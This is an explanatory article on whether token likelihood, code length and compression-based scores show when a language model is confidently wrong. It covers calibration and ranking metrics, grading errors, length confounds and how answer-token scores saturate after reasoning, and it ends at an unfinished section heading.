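# Using likelihood and compression to tell whether a language model is confidently wrong

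## What likelihood and code length say about an answer

A language model is a program that predicts text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To write an answer, the software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Every token in the answer therefore has a probability that the model computed for it.

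Researchers and developers commonly read that list as a confidence score, on the reasoning that answers with high probabilities are more often right. They use the score to help decide which answers to check by hand and which to withhold. Some work puts the same idea in terms of compression, counting an answer as confident if the model's own predictions would compress it into few bits. Both versions miss false answers that score high, because those answers are not flagged for checking or withheld.

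### From token probabilities to bits

The probability of a token depends on the prompt and on everything already in the answer. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these conditional values gives the probability of the complete output:

P(output | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The equation is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent. In the answer "Marie Curie", the token "Curie" may have a probability of 0.99 only because "Marie" came first.

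Code length is the number of bits needed to encode a text with the model's predictions, and it equals minus the base-2 logarithm of that same probability:

code length = −log₂ P = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

A token with probability one half takes one bit to encode, a token with probability one quarter takes two, and a certain token takes none. Arithmetic coding achieves this length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token in turn, keeps a slice whose fraction of the current interval equals the token's probability. The final interval has width P, the probability the model gives the whole text. Specifying a number inside it takes about −log₂ P bits, and anyone with the same model can repeat the slicing to recover the text.

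*Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the code length directly from the width of the last interval, without running the encoder. The result is the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that training minimises when a model learns to predict text. Likelihood and compression under the model are therefore the same quantity in different units, so low likelihood and poor compression count as one sign of error, even if a study lists them as two.

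Take an answer of four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| Whole answer | 0.677 | 0.56 |

The product is 0.677 and the code length is 0.56 bits, or 0.14 bits per token. The geometric mean of the four probabilities, called the length-normalised likelihood, is 0.907. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 1.10, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had 1.1 equally likely tokens to choose from at each step. The lowest token probability is 0.80. All of these are likelihood scores, which are computed from the probabilities of the output's tokens. A reader who sees 0.91 will probably worry less than one who sees 0.68, even though both scores describe the same answer.

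Token probabilities are usually averaged to correct for length. Multiplying numbers below one gives a smaller product with every token, so a long answer looks improbable even if the model was confident at each step. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, accept that the geometric mean often works but add that it has "little theoretical justification". Using it means assuming that uncertainty does not grow with the length of an answer, which is only sometimes roughly true.

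A code length of 0.56 bits is also an idealisation, because real encoders emit whole bits and would need one or two for this answer. The rounding hardly matters for a long document. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the overhead of arithmetic coding at about a bit for the entire text, plus a negligible amount for finite precision. For a short answer, rounding can add more bits than the code length itself, so code length is best treated as a score rather than a file size.

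Bits per token also can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently, because one model's token may cover more text than another's. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes in the original text removes this difference. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) converts the average loss per token from natural-log units to bits by dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693), then divides by the average number of bytes per token. One of the paper's models has a loss of 2.6 on web text where a token covers 3.92 bytes on average, which gives 3.75 bits per token and 0.96 bits per byte.

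### What gzip and compression benchmarks measure

Compression with a language model is different from compression with gzip, the everyday file compressor. Gzip searches the preceding 32 kilobytes for strings that occur again, replaces each repeat with a short pointer, and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, compressed it to 8.9%, although it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. Under the same restriction, gzip reached 48.1%. Most of that gap comes from what the model learned in training about English and the world, which gzip can't use.

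The 8.9% does not include the size of the model, which is many times larger than the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes that decoding the text requires the model's parameters, whose size is negligible only relative to a very large volume of data. The model's size does not matter for scoring answers, since the model is already available.

Gzip turns "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyons" into files of nearly the same size. Those files may be no smaller than the original text, because the header gzip adds can outweigh the savings on a short text. A competent language model would give the two sentences very different code lengths. The gzip ratio (size before compression divided by size after) measures repetition, so it is useful for catching a model stuck in a loop but nearly useless for telling whether a short answer is true.

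Compression benchmarks use a model's probabilities, which makes them easier to mistake for evidence about its answers, but they apply those probabilities to text that other people wrote. For *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) collected 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code from July 2026, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them. They tested 80 base models, which have not had post-training (the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant), and computed each model's code length as a percentage of the text's raw size. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best overall rate, 6.00%, or about 0.48 bits per byte.

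Models that compressed technical text better also did better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with a rank correlation of −0.884 between compression rate and accuracy. The correlation is negative because a lower rate means better compression. This strong correlation is between models, and it does not imply that the answers to which any one model assigns shorter codes are the correct ones. The benchmark requires no free-form answers, and Tan and colleagues note that it does not capture the abilities that post-training adds.

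In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how well models cope with new material by tracking compression month by month on text from 2017 to 2023. They found that compression worsened after a model's training data ended. A model's own answer is a different kind of text, because the model usually wrote those tokens because they were likely. Its code length will therefore tend to be short whether or not the content is true.

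### Three things called confidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) is a fair example of current practice. It averages token log-probabilities over all of an AI agent's messages during scientific tasks and uses the average as a proxy for the model's uncertainty. This may be good enough for comparing kinds of task. For a single answer, however, the average doesn't distinguish between at least three things the model could be uncertain about: the exact string, the meaning in any wording, and whether the answer is correct.

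The token list directly gives only the probability of the exact string. Kuhn and colleagues describe token likelihoods as "representing lexical confidence", that is, confidence in a choice of words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can differ greatly from confidence in the content. When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was asked for the most populous nation in North America and offered "USA" and "Canada", it gave "USA" the higher probability. When "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A.", a name few people write for the same country, it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

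Different wordings of one answer split a fixed total of probability. This does not always change which option ranks highest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the top option stays the same as long as the probability lost to strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two. The split affects a confidence score more than a choice between options, because a string's probability drops whenever other wordings receive some of the total, even if the top option stays the same.

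The probability of a meaning puts those shares back together. It is the sum of the probabilities of every string that expresses the meaning:

P(meaning | prompt) = sum of P(string | prompt) over all strings with that meaning

In an illustration by Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two strings that mean Paris add up to 0.9. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out more generally, in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, that a model entirely certain of a fact can look highly uncertain only because its wording varies.

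Nobody can compute this sum exactly for open-ended text, so researchers sample several answers and group those that agree. The grouping is not always well defined either. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observe in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a complex claim has a vast set of paraphrases that is hard to delimit. Wagner and Abend (2025) ask in *Express Your Doubts* which event a string like "probably heads" should count towards.

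Even an exact sum would only give the probability that the model produces a particular answer, which can be higher or lower than the probability that the answer is correct. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked an instruction-tuned Llama model which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The model answered hydrogen gas with a probability of 0.98, and repeated samples agreed almost completely in meaning. The correct answer is hydrogen chloride.

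The opposite case can arise when a question has many right answers. Lin and colleagues included requests such as naming any prime number below 208. Seven and 101 are different correct answers, not two wordings of one answer, and a model that spreads its probability over dozens of primes gives each of them little. On their set of such questions, GPT-3's probabilities for its own answers were far too low as estimates of how often it was right.

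Wagner and Abend explain why careful wording cannot make the probability a model gives an answer match the probability that the answer is correct. Learning to predict text means matching how often people write something, and people do not report events in proportion to how often they happen. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Training on rewards instead pushes a model towards putting all the probability on the response that scores best. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best possible predictor of the next toss always answers "heads" with probability 1. That generation probability is a poor estimate of the answer's chance of being correct, which is only 60%.

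A likelihood score measures how probable an answer's wording is under the model. It may still track correctness well enough to be useful, which can be tested by measuring calibration, or how closely each score matches the share of answers with that score that are correct.

### What counts as confidently wrong

A confidently wrong answer is an incorrect answer whose confidence score is above a stated threshold. Published figures for such errors can vary widely with the choice of score or threshold.

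Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of wrong and right answers and chose the threshold that minimised the sum of two kinds of mistake, wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They also tried the natural mix, in which right answers far outnumber wrong ones. This gave lower thresholds and so a larger share of "certain" errors, and they rejected it as too favourable to their own thesis. A suitable threshold also depends on the model. In one setting, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter open model, had a probability of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 would count a larger share of its errors as "certain".

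Some definitions of confident error use no probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) looks at wording and finds that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, while 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on an unhedged answer needs the second figure, because the first measures only how many errors sound sure.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six frontier models on questions about a folder of financial documents. It counts a false answer as confidently wrong only if the model gave it freely, before its search budget ran out. When Sánchez added irrelevant files to the folder, the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 89.4% to 77.9%, but its rate of confident errors also fell, from 10.6% to 5.7%. More than half of its answers now came after the budget ran out, so errors among them did not count as confident.

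A confidence threshold can also fail to separate correct answers from errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small on-device model whose confidence on factual questions stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy. At any ordinary threshold, nearly all of such a model's errors and nearly all of its correct answers would count as confident.

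## Measuring whether a score tracks correctness

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a plain reading of calibration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, a score is calibrated if, for every value s:

P(correct | score = s) = s

A finite test can't check this exactly, because few answers share the same score. Researchers therefore use summary measures that compare scores with grades on a set of test answers, and these measures can give completely different results.

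Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A constant score of 0.80 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. A two-level score that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one separates them perfectly, but anyone who reads it as a probability will trust the wrong answers far too much.

### Calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar scores into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to fuller bins:

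ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct and conf_b their mean score. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins, still a common choice. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the name "estimated calibration error" instead, because the figure always comes from a sample.

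All the constant scores fall into one bin, with a mean score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the ECE is 0. For the two-level score, the ECE depends on whether 0.90 and 0.99 share a bin. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use bins that include their lower edge, which puts both values in the top bin. The mean score there is 0.972 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.172. Guo and colleagues use bins that include their upper edge, so 0.90 falls into the bin below. The gap between mean score and accuracy is then 0.01 for the 80 right answers and 0.90 for the 20 wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188.

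Merging two bins can lower the ECE but never raise it, because underconfidence on some answers can cancel overconfidence on others. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an alternative, bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins but still requires choosing the number of bins. In the example, ten bins of ten answers each would keep the two values in separate bins and give an ECE of 0.188.

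The choice of bins may matter less than this suggests. Kim and Kang compared length-normalised likelihood with the confidence that models stated in words, across 20 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing ten-bin ECE with estimators that have no fixed bins changed the difference between the two scores by at most 0.027 on average, although it changed by 0.092 in one case.

A less visible choice, whether to normalize the chosen label's probability, had a larger effect in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), which tested small open models on tasks with a fixed set of labels. The paper computed ECE once from the raw probability of the chosen label and once after dividing that probability by the total for all valid labels. The two versions, which commonly go by the same name, differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, one was 0.891 and the other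 was 0.066.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = max |acc_b − conf_b|

Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It depends on the choice of bins even more than the average error does. For the two-level score, it is 0.172 if the two values share a bin and 0.90 if they do not. A bin with a single answer can also determine the result.

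ECE has the opposite weakness. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a wildly incorrect prediction may barely affect it. In a test of 1,000 answers, five wrong ones with a score of 0.99 can add at most about 0.005 to ECE.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss judge each answer separately and need no bins. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and grade:

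Brier score = (1/n) Σ (s − y)²

Log loss uses the probability that the score implies for the grade the answer received, which is s if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ log₂(s if right, 1 − s if wrong)

Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, meaning the expected result is best when each score equals the true chance of being correct. Unlike ECE, they also improve when the score separates correct answers from wrong ones, so a poor value doesn't show whether the scores are poorly calibrated or rank the answers poorly.

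The constant score has a Brier score of 0.160 and the two-level score has 0.162, so they are almost tied despite having opposite faults. Log loss reverses the order, with 0.722 bits per answer for the constant score and 0.676 for the two-level score. Brier score and log loss differ most on extreme errors, since a wrong answer with a score of 1 adds 1 to the Brier sum but makes the log loss infinite.

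Log loss is the code length of the grades, not of the answers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe a sender who transmits labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) gives the code length as the sum of −log₂ p(label | input).

In the example, the labels are the 100 grades, and the receiver already has the answers and their scores. Encoding the grades without using the scores takes one bit per grade, or 100 bits in total. Using the constant score reduces the total to 72.2 bits, and using the two-level score reduces it to 67.6.

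The code lengths of an answer and its grade differ most when the answer is confidently wrong. Simhi and colleagues recorded a false answer about hydrochloric acid with a probability of 0.98, which takes about 0.03 bits to encode. If a reader took 0.98 as the chance that the answer was correct, the grade "wrong" would take 5.6 bits to encode.

### Ranking measures

AUROC measures order alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

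AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The constant score ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. The two-level score ranks the right answer higher in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. It would still be 1 if the two scores were 0.0002 and 0.0001.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a system withholds its least confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers it gives, and risk is the error rate among them. With the constant score, the system withholds answers at random, so the expected risk is 20% at every level of coverage. With the two-level score, risk stays at zero up to 80% coverage and then climbs to 20% at full coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, which is 0.200 for the constant score and 0.022 for the two-level score.

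AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Useless scores on a model that is right 95% of the time give an AURC of 0.05, while a perfect ranking on a model that is right half the time gives about 0.15. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make this objection to a closely related measure, which looks good for any score if nearly all the answers are good. AURC is therefore a fair way to compare scores on the same answers, but it works poorly across models.

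### Counting confident errors

| Measure | Question it answers | Constant score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | How far is confidence from accuracy on average? | 0 | 0.172 or 0.188 |
| MCE | How large is the gap in the worst bin? | 0 | 0.172 or 0.900 |
| Brier score | How far is each score from its grade, squared? | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Log loss | How many bits does each grade cost, given the score? | 0.722 | 0.676 |
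| AUROC | Do right answers score above wrong ones? | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | What is the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage? | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| Wrong answers above 0.85 | How many errors look confident? | 0 | 20 |

Neither ECE nor AUROC determines the last row. Suppose 1,000 answers all score 0.95 and 950 of them are right. The ECE is 0, but 50 answers are confidently wrong at any threshold below 0.95. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If the two-level score gave wrong answers 0.10 instead of 0.90, the AUROC would still be 1, but the number of wrong answers above 0.85 would fall from 20 to none.

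Anyone reporting on confident errors therefore needs to state a threshold, the number of answers above it and how many of those are wrong. For the two-level score, 20 of the 100 answers above 0.85 are wrong, and none of the 80 above 0.95 are. The error rate above the threshold is one point on the risk-coverage curve and matters most to someone relying on the confident answers. Someone who plans to check only the low-scoring answers also needs the share of all errors that lie above the threshold, because that person will miss those errors. That share is 100% at 0.85 and zero at 0.95.

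### Scores that are not probabilities of correctness

ECE, the Brier score and log loss all treat the score as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, but a likelihood score need not be such an estimate. Code length and perplexity have no upper limit, so ECE can't be computed on them directly. Length-normalised likelihood lies between 0 and 1, but it still need not match accuracy. Kim and Kang make the same point about the token score they study, whose level also changes with the prompt placed before the answer. A high ECE for such a score may mean only that it is on the wrong scale, which a calibration map fitted on graded answers can often correct.

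Huang and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, rank calibration, under which answers with lower uncertainty should on average be better. Let U be any uncertainty measure, such as code length, and let reg(u) be the average correctness of answers whose uncertainty is u. The measure is rank-calibrated if, for every u:

P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u))

If an uncertainty score tracks correctness perfectly, an answer among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty should also be among the 10% with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between an answer's percentile rank by uncertainty (lowest first) and its percentile rank by expected correctness (highest first). To estimate it, Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty into equal-sized bins and compare each bin's uncertainty rank with its rank by average correctness.

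Suppose four bins, ordered from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The middle two are in the wrong order. Of the other three bins, one is less uncertain than the second bin but two are more accurate, a difference of one third. The third bin is also off by one third, and the first and last bins are in the right place. The RCE is the average of 0, ⅓, ⅓ and 0, or about 0.17.

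For answers graded right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that an order-preserving function can always turn a rank-calibrated measure into a calibrated probability. They also prove that RCE and ECE can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither can be inferred from the other. For example, if a model is 80% accurate and its scores are scattered at random between 0.79 and 0.81, the ECE is at most 0.01 but the RCE is 0.5.

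A score can have a low RCE and still barely separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because RCE doesn't measure how steeply accuracy rises as uncertainty falls. If accuracy rose steadily from 79% for the most uncertain answers to 81% for the least uncertain, the RCE would be 0 but the AUROC would be only about 0.51.

Huang and colleagues found that likelihood met this requirement better on some datasets than on others. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the RCE of the negative log-likelihood was about 0.02 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.17 to 0.21 on questions that people had typed into Google. These figures depend on an automatic grader that compares words, which can itself introduce errors.

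### Errors in the grading

Every measure above takes the grades as given. For free-text answers, the grades usually come from an automatic rule that compares each answer with a reference. The widely used ROUGE-L rule finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It then averages the share of the answer's words in that sequence (precision) and the share of the reference's words in it (recall) to get a score called F1. Answers above a chosen F1 count as correct.

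The rule can fail on a plainly correct answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1 but precision is one sixth, so F1 is 0.29. A threshold of 0.3, which some studies use, would mark the answer wrong.

The ROUGE threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which confidence score performs best. When Huang and colleagues graded answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, likelihood looked worse than the other measures at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose between these thresholds.

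*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with another language model as the judge. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Google questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. But for a Llama model, the AUROC barely changed on the same questions, from 0.709 to 0.700, and rose on TriviaQA, from 0.733 to 0.789.

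Human annotators graded 200 answers, a sample chosen to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" verdicts and 74% of the judge's. Because of this selection, the rates don't apply to ordinary answers, but they show that the judge is preferable when the two conflict.

Random grading errors do limited harm. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what happens when the errors have nothing to do with the score. Their result simplifies to:

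measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b is the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. In the worked example, flipping each grade with a probability of 10% would make a about 0.97 and b about 0.69, and the two-level score's AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.83. Every other score's AUROC would shrink towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the scores would still rank in the same order.

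Grader errors that correlate with the score can change that order. If the grader tends to pass wrong answers that score high, or to fail right answers that score low, the measured AUROC will be too high. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested how far a researcher could exploit this by picking a favourable grader. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases under their reference grader and in 44.4% under the most favourable one. They recommend averaging results over several judges, or using tasks such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer exactly. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the variation that came from using only one.

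A stricter rule for marking answers correct can also make calibration look better without changing any score. Kim and Kang first counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one, then required an exact match. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. Where token scores had been below accuracy, this drop brought the two closer together.

Some grading faults are large enough to hide every other effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but graded only the first character of each output. Since the outputs began with words such as "Let" or "First", measured accuracy fell by 72–88%, and all five models scored below chance. Searching the same outputs for the stated answer recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. A study of confident errors that used the faulty grader would have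 counted many correct answers as errors.

### Length as a hidden common cause

Output length can affect both the score and the grade. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, and ROUGE-L F1 falls with every added word that isn't in the reference. A long correct answer can therefore get a low score and be graded "wrong", and the evaluation counts this as a success for the score even though the answer's length caused both results.

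Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by combining eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets. Baselines that used only the length of the answer were competitive with real uncertainty methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model judges. The language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

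Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, but only after checking them against human judgments for the task. They also warn against using one model both as judge and as part of the confidence method, because its mistakes could then affect both the correctness labels and the confidence scores.

*The Illusion of Progress*, however, found that length remained informative even under a language-model judge. For Mistral, with examples in the prompt, answer length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, perplexity did better, at 0.784 compared with 0.671 for length. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary, while *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals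 as wrong, and a refusal is often longer than a name or a date.

Length can thus be a real clue to error and also a flaw in the test. Dividing by length doesn't reliably remove its effect, since perplexity is already an average per token and still had a correlation with length of 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral. A better safeguard is to report a length-only baseline next to every likelihood score and to measure AUROC separately among answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured AUROC within four length groups for a detector of unsupported outputs. It stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four, so differences in length cannot account for most of the detector's success. AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but 31 cases are too few to show a real decline.

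## Choosing which tokens to score and how to combine them

A model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then only a few that state the answer. A likelihood score can use all of these tokens or only the answer tokens, and there are several ways to combine their probabilities into one number. Together, these two choices can move the score for the same output from almost 1 to well below 1.

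### Answer tokens or the full output

School mathematics makes the comparison easy because the answer is a single number at the end. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) ran five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on word problems from three datasets: 1,319 from GSM8K (grade-school math), 400 from GSMHard (GSM8K with much larger numbers) and 300 from SVAMP (short arithmetic problems). Each model wrote its reasoning and then the final number after a marker. For every output, they took the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, once over the answer tokens and once over the full output. None of these four scores requires running the model again. The table gives the ECE of each, computed with ten bins.

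| Model | Dataset | Error rate | Answer, arithmetic | Answer, geometric | Full, arithmetic | Full, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.165 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| | GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.615 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| | SVAMP | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.092 |
| | GSMHard | 0.742 | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.636 | 0.597 |
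| | SVAMP | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.350 | 0.304 | 0.302 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| | GSMHard | 0.680 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| | SVAMP | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| | GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| | SVAMP | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
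| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| | GSMHard | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 |
| | SVAMP | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

A full-output score has the lowest ECE in all 15 pairings of model and dataset. The full output has a lower ECE than the answer tokens in all 15 pairings with the arithmetic mean and in 14 with the geometric mean. The exception is Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, where the ECE is 0.033 for the full output and 0.028 for the answer tokens. Some of the other gaps are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap.

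The largest gap is for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, where the model was right 35.0% of the time. ECE was 0.622 with the arithmetic mean over answer tokens and 0.320 with the geometric mean over the full output. The full-output score is still poor. Its Brier score was 0.299, worse than the 0.228 that a constant score of 0.35 on every answer would have achieved.

Sampling settings may explain part of that gap. Ma and colleagues used each model's recommended settings, and Llama-3.1-8B was the only model to run at a temperature of 1.0, with no limit on which tokens it could sample. The others ran at 0.6 or 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. Unlikely tokens in the reasoning lower the full-output average, and for an overconfident model any lower score means a lower ECE, even if the drop is unrelated to the answer.

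*Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four sets of competition problems and reports much higher ECEs than Ma and colleagues, averaging 39.3% for the geometric mean over the full output and 42.4% for the arithmetic mean. The two papers' figures should not be compared, because those in *Probability is Not Enough* hardly vary with accuracy. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the geometric mean had an ECE of 43.6% on a set where the model was right 76.1% of the time and 42.4% on a set where it was right 9.1% of the time. At 76.1% accuracy, an overconfident score can exceed accuracy by at most 23.9 points. The reported ECEs would make sense if the test samples held about as many wrong outputs as right ones.

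### Why answer tokens saturate after reasoning

For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the answer-token ECE in the table equals the error rate (0.042 at 95.8% accuracy and 0.190 at 81.0%). This would happen if every answer scored almost 1, because the gap between the score and accuracy would then be the error rate. The MCE and the Brier score on GSMHard are also 0.190, as they would be for a constant score of 1.

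Scores this close to the maximum of 1 are saturated, and the Llama models' scores also come close to it. On GSMHard, one of these models answered only 35.0% of problems correctly, but its ECE of 0.622 implies an average answer-token score of about 0.97.

The reason lies in what these probabilities are conditional on. The chance that a model gives a particular answer is a sum over all the reasoning it might write first:

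P(answer | question) = sum over r of P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Here r is one complete piece of reasoning. The answer tokens give only the last factor, and only for the r that the model wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem end with "so the total is 12", and the rest reach other totals. If the model then copies its own total with a probability of 0.999, the score is 0.999 on every attempt, whichever total it reached.

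*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this implicit answer conditioning and tests it on models that take both images and text. The paper uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The PRR compares the errors avoided by withholding the lowest-scoring answers with the errors a perfect ranking would avoid. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1 and a random one has 0. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 63.6% of the time without reasoning and 70.4% when the prompt asked for reasoning. A version trained to reason reached 80.3%. When answers were scored by the product of the answer-token probabilities, the PRR fell over the same three conditions from 0.432 to 0.219 and then to 0.011.

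Saturation alone need not ruin the ranking. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.99999 fall in the same bin but can still be ordered, and Ma and colleagues greatly reduced the ECE of saturated scores with calibration maps. In the MathVista result, however, almost no useful ranking remained. The size of the loss depends on the task. It was smaller on MMMU-Pro-Vision, an exam-style test, where the PRR fell from 0.450 to 0.357 for the version trained to reason.

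A masking experiment supports the explanation. On 3,900 questions about images, Welch and colleagues replaced every mention of the predicted answer in the reasoning with a blank, then remeasured the answer's probability. The answers stayed the same, so the accuracy did too. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Masking cannot simply be applied to mathematics, though, because on MathVista even random blanks seriously harmed the ranking, perhaps by breaking up the calculation.

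Text-only models also settle on an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured confidence in the final answer after each reasoning step and found values mostly near 0 or 1. The open model Gemma-4-26B often settled after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the answer's probability jumps suddenly partway through the reasoning. Any uncertainty appeared before that jump, and the answer tokens come long after it.

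Scoring the answer tokens is a bad default when a model reasons before answering. A model that answers directly often produces no other tokens to score, and Welch and colleagues found that answer-token scores ranked answers well in that setting.

### Product, means and minimum

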